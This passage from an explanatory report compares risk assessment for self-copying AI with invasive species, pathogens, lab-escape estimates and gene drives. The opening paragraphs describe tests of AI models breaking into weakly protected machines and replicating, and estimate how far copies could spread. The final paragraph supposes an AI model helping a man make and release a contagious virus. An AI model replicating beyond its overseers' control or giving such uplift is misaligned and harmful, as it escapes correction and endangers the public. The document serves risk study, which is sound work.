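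Weak defences are the more serious problem, because they affect R directly. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the protection real companies use and stored login details where few real systems would. They reply that AI systems are also getting better at attacking harder targets, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. They think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding enough machines that are both poorly protected and powerful enough to run a model.

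None of these studies measured R in the outside world, but a rough calculation shows what it would depend on. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Suppose that a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, as in the third step. It would then need to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself, on average. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the time companies typically take to detect an intruder. A copy that survived that long would make 240 attempts, giving an R of about 14.

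Now suppose that only one machine in 50 is as weak as the ones in the test, and that attempts on the rest always fail. R falls to about 0.3, and a single release would produce fewer than two copies in total, on average. The laboratory success rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many suitable machines are within reach, which no test of the model alone can measure.

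## How invasive species are assessed for risk

Laboratory tests of self-copying software don't show how many suitable machines it could reach. Ecologists have a similar problem when a trader wants to import a foreign plant or fish, because they have to predict how it will fare somewhere it has never lived. Unlike AI researchers, they can check their methods against a long record of past introductions.

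Many foreign species do little harm, so the US government calls a foreign species "invasive" only if its introduction harms, or is likely to harm, the economy, the environment or human health. *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016) uses this definition and takes "harm" to mean net harm, since some species also bring benefits.

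### Why a living invader differs from a spill

A living population can grow as it spreads, so its effects may be just as strong a hundred miles from where it started, whereas a spilled chemical usually becomes diluted.

Official guidance broadly supports this distinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses one framework for chemical, physical and biological hazards, but its *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) add survival and reproduction as factors for living ones. Both are hard to predict because some spores stay alive for years in bad conditions and reproduction rates vary with the surroundings. The agency therefore advises assessors to work through several scenarios.

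Living hazards also move in ways that are hard to forecast. The EPA distinguishes diffusion, a gradual spread outwards from the first site, from jump-dispersal, in which something carries the organism a long way at irregular intervals. Gypsy moths have jumped as egg masses stuck to vehicles, and zebra mussels have jumped in boats' ballast water. A species that spreads in both ways can be very difficult to track.

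Assessors can often plot a chemical's harm against its dose. The EPA thinks this can work for some pathogens too, for example by relating the number of spores to the damage on a leaf. But it warns that such simple relationships may be inappropriate for introduced species, and notes that many strategies for reducing the risk focus on keeping these species out.

Spills do not always become more dilute, however. In one of the EPA's examples, water birds called grebes that feed in a mercury-contaminated lake may take in far more mercury from fish than from the water. Mercury can become more concentrated as it passes along a food chain, but it does not reproduce, so the total amount is still limited.

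The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty to keep plant pests from crossing borders, sets out how to assess their risk in ISPM 11, *Pest risk analysis for quarantine pests* (2013). Assessors examine entry, establishment, spread and economic damage. For genetically modified organisms, they also consider the capacity to survive "without human intervention", which is close to what makes a hazard autonomous. In March 2026, the IPPC was still working on a reorganised version of the standard (IPPC, 2026).

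An organism can count as a hazard under EPA and IPPC criteria without having an aim. The IPPC also doesn't require it to establish a population, because a pest that dies out after one season may already have ruined a harvest.

### The stages of an invasion

Botanists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers a plant had to cross, and zoologists as a series of stages an animal passed through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two. The last column of this table adds who or what usually drives each stage.

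| Stage | Barrier | How the organism gets past it | Usual driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | It travels beyond its native range | People |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | It escapes, or someone releases it | People |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction | The population sustains itself over several generations | The organism |
| Spread | Dispersal and environment | Its descendants reach new places and breed there | The organism, sometimes with human transport |

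Some organisms skip the barrier of captivity. Ships carry thousands of marine animals around the world every hour in their ballast water and release them straight into the sea. Other organisms may survive and breed in a new place but fail to establish themselves because their population still shrinks. Those that do establish themselves must do so again in each new place they reach, usually in conditions less and less like those where they started.

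The same species can reach different stages in different places. Budgerigars, which come from Australia, occasionally escape from captivity in Britain but do not survive long in the wild. On Tresco, an island off Cornwall, a small flock bred in the wild from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people fed and sheltered it. In Florida, budgerigars multiplied and spread widely before their numbers collapsed for unknown reasons.

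An introduced species can fail to establish itself even when people want it to succeed. Australian authorities wanted insects to attack *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive shrub, and released 14 species after testing. One beetle, *Sibinia fastigiata*, never established itself despite repeated releases, perhaps because the shrub flowers at a different time in Australia. A moth, *Carmenta mimosa*, had spread through almost the whole infested area by 2004, partly because people moved it.

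An invasion can therefore be human-driven at first and autonomous later. The change happens at establishment, when the population no longer needs anyone to bring in more individuals. It is not always complete, since a driver may still carry moth eggs to the next state, though that driver probably doesn't know about the eggs and certainly isn't trying to spread moths.

Blackburn and colleagues designed their scheme for invasions that people cause, so the human role in the early stages is partly a matter of definition. Birds and seeds also reach new places without human help. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that these natural colonisers go through the same stages of introduction, establishment and spread, and face the same barriers to survival and reproduction. They accept that distinguishing human from natural arrivals is useful for policy, but doubt that it is a good way to divide the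 science. If they are right, knowing who brought a species may help to prevent the next introduction, but it is little help in predicting what the species will do once it arrives.

### The Burmese python in Florida

Burmese pythons, which are native to southeast Asia, came to the United States as pets. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service puts the number imported between 1975 and 2018 at more than 180,000. Some escaped and owners released others. According to National Geographic's *Florida has a python problem*, pythons have lived wild at the southern tip of the state since at least 1979.

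Once people had transported and introduced the python, it did not need them for the next stage. Southern Florida is warm and wet, and pythons swim well, tolerate salt water and eat many kinds of animal. They have few predators there, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a year. Willson, Dorcas and Snow concluded in *Identifying plausible scenarios for the establishment of invasive Burmese pythons* (2011) that the simplest explanation for the population was the release of a fairly small number of snakes before 1985. If so, most owners who released pythons after that added to a population that would have grown anyway.

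Biologists assumed the pythons they found were individual escapes until around 2000, when they confirmed that the snakes were breeding in Everglades National Park. Dorcas (2012) reported that pythons lived throughout the park and across thousands of square kilometres of southern Florida. National Geographic now puts their range at nearly a third of the state.

The Fish and Wildlife Service, citing Dorcas, says that sightings of some mammal species fell by 95% after the pythons became established. The timing alone does not prove that the snakes were responsible, and Dorcas notes that the historical data needed to measure the effects of an invasion are often missing. But pythons do eat marsh rabbits, which were once abundant, as well as wood storks and alligators. They also carry an Asian lung parasite, which arrived through the pet trade and now infects native snakes.

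Such delays are common with reptiles. Brown treesnakes arrived on Guam before 1950 and devastated its native animals, but biologists took more than 30 years to identify them as a cause of the losses.

Removing the pythons has proved very difficult. Searchers have less than a 1% chance of detecting any given python, and in the national park they find about one per eight hours of searching. Baited traps have failed, probably because pythons ambush their prey and have plenty to eat. Dogs search 2.5 times as fast as people, but in the Florida heat they can cover only five miles a day because they cannot sniff while panting. Researchers have also put radio transmitters in "scout snakes", which lead them to other pythons in the breeding season.

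Hunters and contractors removed roughly 15,000 pythons between 2000 and about 2022. If they laid the largest clutches, 150 females could produce that many eggs in a single year, although most hatchlings die young.

The federal government banned imports of the species without a permit in 2012, after the snakes had already passed through all four stages. A ban can still prevent new releases, but the wild snakes would have kept breeding even if every python owner in Florida had become perfectly careful that year.

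### Introduction pressure

Introduction pressure, which ecologists call propagule pressure, is how many individuals arrive and how often. The IPPC advises assessors to consider how many routes a pest could enter by, and how often and in what quantity it travels along them.

At a reproduction number of 1.5, where a single introduction dies out about 42% of the time, ten independent ones all fail only about once in 6,000 times. More generally, if each of n introductions fails with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

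1 − qⁿ

Repetition can make an unlikely event probable. If each introduction of a species has a 1% chance of establishing a population, a hundred introductions have a 63% chance of establishing at least one, and five hundred have a 99% chance.

This calculation assumes that the introductions fail independently. If there is instead a 42% chance that the winters are too cold for the species to survive, then there is a 42% chance that all ten introductions fail for that reason, and any further ones would fail too. An assessor therefore needs to know what caused earlier failures before treating them as reassuring. Introductions of budgerigars to Britain have kept failing, but Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in South Africa as species that succeeded where earlier introductions had failed.

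The size of each introduction matters as well as the number of introductions. Suppose a species needs at least 20 individuals in one place to find mates and survive. Ten releases of ten animals, each in a different place, would all fail, while one release of a hundred might succeed. But if a hard frost kills every newcomer in three years out of ten, a single large release has a 30% chance of failing for that reason alone. Ten large releases in ten different years would almost certainly include some that avoided the frost. The IPPC recommends that assessors estimate the critical population size where possible.

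### From arrival to damage

Lodge and colleagues combine the stages into a formula for the probability of harm:

Probability of harm = P(introduction) × P(establishment) × P(spread) × P(impact)

A government can multiply the probability of harm by the size of the damage to get the expected loss, and compare that with the cost of prevention. Suppose that a new pet lizard is 90% likely to escape or be released, 10% likely to establish itself if it does, 50% likely to spread after that and 50% likely to do damage if it spreads. The probability of harm is 2.25%. If the damage would be $200 million, the expected loss is $4.5 million. Halving the chance of escape or release would reduce the expected loss by $2.25 million, so it would be worth paying up to that much for better cages and checks on owners that achieved this.

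Unlike the formula that security analysts use, this one has no term for threat or intent. People's behaviour does affect the first factor, the probability of introduction. Lodge and colleagues put it close to 1 for any species in the pet trade, because releases and escapes are so common, and much lower for a species that occasionally clings to a ship's hull. The other three factors depend mostly on the organism and its surroundings.

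Lodge and colleagues treat the steps as independent, which can cause the same kind of error as in the security formula. The IPPC points out that a pest that spreads easily may also establish itself easily. Suppose half the species in a trade have a 90% chance of completing each of these two steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the true share that completes both is 41%, because the same species tend to succeed at both. Multiplying is valid for a single species if each probability assumes that the previous step has already happened.

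The formula also needs a figure for the damage. In *Impact* (1999), Parker, Simberloff and colleagues proposed a way to calculate it:

Impact = range × abundance × effect per individual

Range is the area the species occupies, abundance is the average number of individuals per unit of that area, and effect is the harm each individual does, by whatever measure the assessor chooses. For example, if a snake occupies 5,000 square kilometres at a density of four per square kilometre, and each snake eats 25 native mammals a year, the population eats 500,000 mammals a year. Keeping the snake out of half of that area would save as many mammals as halving its density everywhere.

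The three quantities are often hard to measure. Searchers miss more than 99% of pythons, so nobody can count them accurately. If the estimate of abundance is ten times too low, the estimated impact will be too. The effect per individual can also change as the population grows. The first snakes in a marsh may eat mostly rabbits, and later ones may have to eat something else once the rabbits are gone. Even a rare animal can do a great deal of damage if its individual effect is large enough. Blackburn and colleagues mention a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia and had an impact without founding a population.

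Assessments still usually focus on whether a species can establish itself. Reed, Willson and colleagues (2012) suggest in *Ecological correlates of invasion impact for Burmese pythons in Florida* that managers with many introduced species should also compare how widely each could spread and how much harm it could do. Otherwise they may spend money on species that will survive but have little impact.

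### Screening species before they arrive

A detailed assessment of one species can take months or years, so governments rarely carry one out. Most screening uses quicker methods based on a species' traits or its record of invading other places.

Australia introduced the best-known questionnaire for plants. Assessors answer up to 49 questions about where a plant grows, whether it has become a weed elsewhere, whether it has undesirable traits such as thorns or toxicity, and how it reproduces and spreads. The answers add up to a score. Assessors accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and investigate further if it scores from 1 to 6.

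Pheloung, Williams and Halloy (1999) tested the questionnaire on 370 plants already in Australia, which experts had classified as serious weeds, minor weeds or harmless. It rejected every serious weed or flagged it for further investigation, and rejected only 7% of the harmless plants. Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) compared tests from several parts of the world and found that the questionnaire correctly rejected about 90% of major invaders and accepted about 70% of harmless plants. These tests may slightly overstate its accuracy, because assessors can answer more questions about a plant that is already a well-known weed.

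Statistical methods need less information. Researchers use a computer to look for patterns in the traits of past invaders, and the resulting test typically uses one to seven traits. They check it by building the test from all but one species and seeing whether it classifies the omitted species correctly, then repeating this for every species. Lodge and colleagues report an accuracy of 75 to 92% for questionnaires and statistical tests across many kinds of organism. Researchers used one such test to screen more than 750 fish species not yet sold around the Great Lakes.

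Newer machine-learning methods do slightly better, at least in one region. UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions* describes a system for plants on Caribbean islands that its developers say is more than 90% accurate. Strong clues to invasiveness included a record of invasion elsewhere, several generations in one growing season, and more than one way of reproducing, such as by both seeds and cuttings. The developers have not yet tested the system in other regions, where they may need to train new models.

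The US Fish and Wildlife Service uses a still simpler method that takes only hours. The agency's *What are Ecological Risk Screening Summaries and Why Are They Important?* explains that assessors compare temperature and rainfall in the species' known range with the climate of the United States, then check whether the species has caused harm elsewhere. They call a species high-risk if it has a well-documented history of invasion and the US climate suits it, and low-risk if neither is true. They class many species as uncertain because the agency requires strong evidence for the other two categories.

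Lodge and colleagues report that one of them, Reuben Keller, tested a similar method on 154 foreign freshwater fish species that people had already introduced to the mainland United States. Keller used only what assessors could have known when each species first appeared there.

| What the fish went on to do | Share the method would have called invasive |
|---|---|
| Failed to establish | 16% |
| Established with no impact | 22% |
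| Established with minor impact | 62% |
| Established with major impact | 74% |

This is a good result for a method that uses two pieces of information, but the method would have missed about a quarter of the most damaging fish. Climate can mislead because a species may tolerate more than its native range suggests. An island lizard, for instance, may never have had the chance to live anywhere colder. The agency's overall score covers the whole mainland, so assessors also need to check its map for species that could live in only one corner of the country, as a tropical snake might in southern Florida. A species that nobody has ever moved has no record elsewhere, so the best single predictor is missing for the newest hazards. The agency does not treat this screening as a substitute for a full assessment.

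### The base-rate problem

The main criticism of such tests is that they can be right about most species and still be wrong about most of those they flag as pests, because pests are rare (Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, *When to Ignore Advice*, 1999).

Suppose a country screens 1,000 foreign species, of which 20 (2%) would become pests, using a test that is right 85% of the time for pests and harmless species alike. The test flags 17 of the 20 pests, but also 147 of the 980 harmless species. Only 17 of the 164 flagged species, or about one in ten, would become pests.

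A more accurate test helps, but the result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all species that would become pests:

| Base rate | True pests among flagged species, test 85% accurate | True pests among flagged species, test 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 28% |
| 10% | 39% | 68% |
| 30% | 71% | 89% |

At a base rate of 2%, most of the alarms from even a 95% accurate test are false. Smith and colleagues concluded that a government would do better to ignore an 85% accurate test unless letting in a pest costs at least eight times as much as keeping out a useful plant. The threshold is this high because, at the same base rate, the test wrongly excludes 147 harmless species for every 17 pests it stops, or between eight and nine per pest.

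The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the test is useless. Only three of the 836 species that pass are pests, so screening cuts the share of pests among imports from 2% to about 0.4%. Whether that is worth wrongly excluding 147 species depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Lodge and colleagues reply that wrongly excluding a harmless species costs little compared with the damage an invader does. Gardeners who cannot buy one shrub will usually buy another, so adding one more species to a market hardly increases total sales. If each harmless species is worth $100,000 to the country and each pest does $10 million of damage, using the test loses $14.7 million in trade but prevents $170 million in damage. They also cite several economic studies that found a net benefit from screening at current accuracy. Their argument is weaker for a plant with no good substitute, such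 as a crop that would grow where others fail.

### Why prevention is usually cheaper

The cost of dealing with an invader also rises at each stage. If a population doubles every year and removing each animal costs the same, waiting ten years makes the job about a thousand times more expensive. Lodge and colleagues conclude from recent research that prevention brings the greatest long-term net benefit. Eradication is sometimes possible, and they list successes against mammals on islands and against an invasive seaweed. But someone has to find a small population before it can be removed cheaply, and people are least likely to notice hard-to-detect animals such as pythons early. Willson and colleagues stress that early action is critical for these animals.

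Researchers are trying to make early detection easier, for example by testing water for traces of an animal's DNA. In Florida, these tests can show whether pythons are present, but the results are hard to interpret in flowing water, and people still have to find the snakes.

Some invasions can be prevented without predicting which species will become pests. It makes sense to judge pet species one by one, because dealers know which animals they sell and customers want some of them. But a ship's captain seldom knows which organisms are living in the ballast water, and nobody wants any of them, so port authorities can require ships to treat all the water. If it held no pests, the only loss is the cost of treatment.

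## How pathogens are assessed for risk

Laboratories and health agencies usually know which pathogen they are assessing, and much of the assessment depends on whether it spreads from person to person.

### Contagious and non-contagious agents

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, but none infected anyone else. The toll depended on how many spores were in the envelopes and where the mail carried them.

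A single traveller can start a smallpox outbreak. In 1972 a pilgrim brought the disease home to Yugoslavia, where doctors had not seen a case for about 40 years. It infected 175 people and killed 35 before the authorities stopped it with quarantine, roadblocks and about 18 million vaccinations.

Anthrax used in an attack is an amplifier. It lets one person harm many others, but the supply of spores limits the harm. Smallpox would be an autonomous hazard, because it would keep spreading from person to person after its release, even if the attacker wanted to stop it.

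A non-contagious agent can still last a long time. British scientists tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the island stayed closed to the public until 1990, but the danger stayed roughly where the tests had put it. Some pathogens fall between contagious and non-contagious. H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it. It has not kept spreading among humans because its reproduction number in people is below 1, but assessors worry that this could change.

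### Risk groups and grids

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) asks laboratories to judge how likely a pathogen is to infect someone or escape, and how severe the consequences would be. Laboratories rate each on a three-level scale, and a grid combines the two ratings into an overall risk level. For example, an unlikely event with severe consequences is medium risk, while a likely event with severe consequences is very high risk. The likelihood depends on the work as well as the pathogen, so a clinic that tests swabs for a virus may reach a lower rating than a laboratory that grows the same virus in bulk.

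Many countries also sort pathogens into four risk groups. In the manual's 2004 edition, group 3 pathogens cause serious disease but do not ordinarily spread between people. Group 4 pathogens cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. The British list puts anthrax in group 3 and smallpox in group 4. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, but the list puts it in group 3 because doctors can usually treat it.

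Ratings like these help a laboratory choose its precautions, but they are coarse. A grid with three levels of consequence may give the same rating to the death of one technician and the death of a million people.

### Scoring a flu virus

A health agency that has to decide which flu vaccines to develop first needs a finer ranking. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a tool for this, which it describes in *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*. The tool covers flu viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. It assesses how likely a virus is to start spreading steadily from person to person ("emergence") and how much damage it would do if that happened ("impact").

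To assess the risk from a flu virus, the CDC asks experts to score it from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. The CDC averages the scores for each criterion, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. A total below 4 counts as low risk, and a total of 8 or more as high. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) report gives a full example, using an H5N1 virus from a person in Texas who caught it during an outbreak among dairy cattle.

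| Criterion | Score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 4.75 | 0.293 | 0.143 |
| Transmission between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.193 | 0.034 |
| Ability to bind to human cells | 3.00 | 0.143 | 0.065 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 9.14 | 0.110 | 0.193 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Genetic signs of danger | 6.50 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
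| Poor match with existing vaccines | 4.71 | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| Geographic spread in animals | 6.17 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.021 | 0.293 |
| Lack of effective drugs | 3.40 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

The virus scored 7 for transmission because it passed through the air to four of six ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. It scored only 3 for binding because it still attached mainly to the receptor type found in birds. It scored highest for population immunity, since fewer than 5% of people tested in earlier studies had antibodies to H5N1.

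Both totals fall in the moderate band. They reflect the risk the virus might pose in the future, and the CDC rated the immediate risk to the public as low. CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* reports similar scores for two later H5N1 viruses, with 5.59 and 5.91 for one from California and 5.21 and 6.0 for one from Washington state.

The weights are less precise than they look. Both columns contain the same ten numbers in a different order, and those numbers match a standard formula that needs only a ranking. The top weight, for example, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10. In effect, experts only rank the criteria, and the size of each weight follows from the formula.

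Adding the scores also fails to reflect that a virus that cannot spread between people cannot cause a pandemic, however high its other scores. Multiplying them, as the formula for invasive species does, would capture this. If the Texas virus became perfectly adapted to human cells and its binding score rose from 3 to 10, its emergence total would rise by only one point, to 6.79, and it would still be rated a moderate risk.

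In scoring a flu virus's risk of emergence, the tool gives the most weight to human infections so far. Yet the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby pointed out in 2014 that nobody had ever observed human cases of a flu virus before it caused a pandemic. Poor surveillance in the past may partly explain this, but the lack of such observations is a reason to believe the CDC's statement that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic. The tool is better suited to deciding where to spend money on vaccines and research.

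None of the ten criteria concerns anybody's intentions, so the tool avoids the trouble that the threat formula has with viruses.

### Potential pandemic pathogens and the policy of 2026

In 2017 the US government defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people, and also likely to be highly virulent, meaning that it causes serious illness or death. Anthrax doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't spread among people, and a common cold virus doesn't because it rarely does much harm. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) also requires that the pathogen not already be circulating in people, and gives the 1918 flu and SARS as examples.

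The definition of a potential pandemic pathogen no longer decides what research American scientists may do with federal money. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, replaced the 2017 guidance and a 2024 policy, and it does not define the term. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, more stable or resistant to treatment, enabling it to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct agent.

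This definition is broader than the old one. An experiment that made anthrax resistant to antibiotics could now fall under the ban, even though resistance would not make anthrax contagious. Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding if an independent panel concludes that it falls outside the ban. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop it at once and report it within 24 hours.

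The policy has gaps, some of them temporary. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed rules, and an earlier executive order suspends the riskier work until the new system is running. The government also acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research, including privately funded work.

### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Governments began to argue about these experiments after Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and a second group made H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for similar work. Supporting the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered a rough calculation of the risk:

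Expected deaths = P(infection) × P(wide spread) × deaths in a pandemic

The estimated chance of infection comes from American records of four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simple models gave a 5 to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in a given year.

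Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38% of humanity, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of the infected would die. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They also give the toll of the pandemic itself as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure seems to be a slip. With seven billion people, their own inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits their expected toll.)

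Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate differs from the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows the sources of this difference and the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

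| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, per worker, for a team of ten | about 14 | Laboratories report too few infections, and a short record without any proves little |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Many staff in the accident records were vaccinated too |
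| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Many of them also had prompt treatment |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to reveal dangers to people |

Most of the gap between the two sides' estimates comes from the chance that the virus spreads widely. The last three rows together divide that chance by 20,000, while the first four divide the chance of infection by about 2,000. The two sides also disagree about how deadly an escaped virus would be, but lowering the death rate from 60% to 1% reduces the estimate only sixtyfold.

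Fouchier called the tenfold reduction an assumption and said that exact figures for individual safety measures did not exist. In his favor, a decade of similar flu experiments had produced no known escapes. None of the 11 laboratory infections that Americans reported from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. But other viruses have escaped and spread. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in the 1970s and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Asia in 2003 and 2004.

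The more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of safeguards that can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If they always work as he assumed, they divide the risk by 5 × 100, or 500. But if workers miss one exposure in ten, those exposures get neither drugs nor quarantine, so the two safeguards together divide the risk by only about 10, and better drugs would barely change that.

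Accidents can also bypass every precaution in a laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the CDC in which staff sent material out of secure rooms because they wrongly thought it was harmless or free of a deadly bird flu virus, so the people who received it had no reason to take special care. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) similarly points out that Fouchier's defence of his laboratory concentrated on its mechanical systems, although people's mistakes cause a large share of incidents.

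Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that their estimate might be too high for laboratories with extra safeguards, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Their accident rate could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include less secure laboratories but the count of four infections excludes them.

The firm Gryphon Scientific later assessed the research for the US government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the yearly chance of a US accident with such pathogens causing a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1%. Because this figure covers the whole country, it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is far higher than Fouchier's. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), argued in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the field still lacked basic research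 on laboratory safety.

### Why a very small probability can matter most

If a laboratory has a 0.2% chance each year of infecting a worker with a non-contagious agent, the expected deaths are at most about 0.002 a year. If the agent is contagious and each infection has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 17 million people, the expected deaths rise to about 1,700 a year. Almost all of that risk comes from a pandemic that would happen on average once in 10,000 years, so an assessor who reported only the most likely result of an accident, one sick worker, would leave it out.

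Not every tiny probability deserves the same attention. If Fouchier is right, the expected toll is far below one death a year even for the deadliest virus that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered. But suppose there is a 1% chance that he made a mistake and the true risk is 0.01% a year, the bottom of his critics' range. The overall probability is then about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his figure, and the expected toll is 17 deaths. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that when a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong usually matters more than the answer.

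The total risk also grows with the number of laboratories and the years they operate. In 2017, 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be between 1.4% and 13%.

Critics can answer that the same reasoning could stop almost any research, because someone can always imagine an unlikely catastrophe. The reasoning also leaves out the harm that the research might prevent. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, a risk of about 3% a year. If the 14 laboratories add a risk of 0.14% a year, the low end of the range, their work would offset that risk by making natural pandemics just 4 or 5% less likely, assuming that laboratory and natural pandemics are equally deadly. At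 the high end, the work would have to prevent more than 40% of natural pandemics.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that it prevents many. They argue that the mutations such experiments identify are an unreliable guide to danger. The 2009 pandemic virus, for example, lacked one of the best known. They would also compare the experiments with the safer flu research that the same money could buy, not with doing nothing. This seems the right comparison, and it makes the riskiest experiments considerably harder to justify.

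The 2026 policy is not well suited to such risks. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome when experts think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes experiments where the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. If a pathogen could spread worldwide, however, a highly unlikely outcome may account for most of the expected deaths. The rule is still workable for reviewers, who would otherwise have to examine every experiment.

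### Gene drives

Biologists can also build organisms that are meant to spread. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its young, while a gene drive is a piece of genetic material that passes to a larger share. A drive that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. If the copying works half the time, about three-quarters of the young inherit the drive. Scientists hope to use gene drives to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria or to get rid of pests.

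Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled what would happen if a few engineered animals got loose. In their model, a rare drive tends to spread when

f × (1 + P) > 1

Here P is the chance that the cut leads to a copy, and f is how well carriers survive and breed compared with wild animals. With P at 0.5 and f at 0.9, the product (1 + P) × f is 1.35, so the drive becomes about a third more common each generation even though it makes its carriers 10% less successful. An ordinary gene with the same disadvantage would become a tenth less common each generation and eventually disappear. Much as with the reproduction number, a drive spreads only if the product is above 1.

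Noble and colleagues found that resistance usually keeps an escaped gene drive from taking over completely but doesn't keep it from spreading widely. Other researchers had suggested that resistance would stop the drive, because a faulty repair often leaves a chromosome that the drive can no longer cut. In a simulated population of 500, releasing ten animals almost guaranteed an invasion. To hold the drive's average peak below 10%, more than half of the population had to be resistant beforehand. In simulations of five groups of 100 animals, one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive nearly certain to reach another group.

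These results come from models of drives that alter a population. A drive designed to wipe out a pest might eliminate its local hosts, and itself, before reaching the next group. Larger families also make chance losses more common, so releasing seven mosquitoes is roughly equivalent to releasing one animal in the basic model. Noble and colleagues think that most laboratory drives would probably cause no ecological change even if they spread. They worry more that an accident would turn the public against a technology that could save millions of lives.

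For example, New Zealand wants to eliminate possums, rats and stoats by 2050 and has reportedly considered using gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that a self-propagating drive could spread by accident. Possums are native to Australia and protected there, so a few stowaways on a ship could spread the drive to a population its designers never meant to affect.

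Some gene drives are designed to limit their own spread. In a "daisy chain" drive, each element helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first, so the elements are lost one after another and the drive stops after some generations. Its reach therefore depends on how many animals people release, which makes it more like anthrax than smallpox.

### When AI helps someone make a contagious agent

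Suppose a man with some training in biology wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill to make a contagious virus. An AI model helps him with the steps he would have failed at, and he releases the virus in a crowded station. The police arrest him the next morning and the AI company closes his account, but the number of cases still doubles every week.

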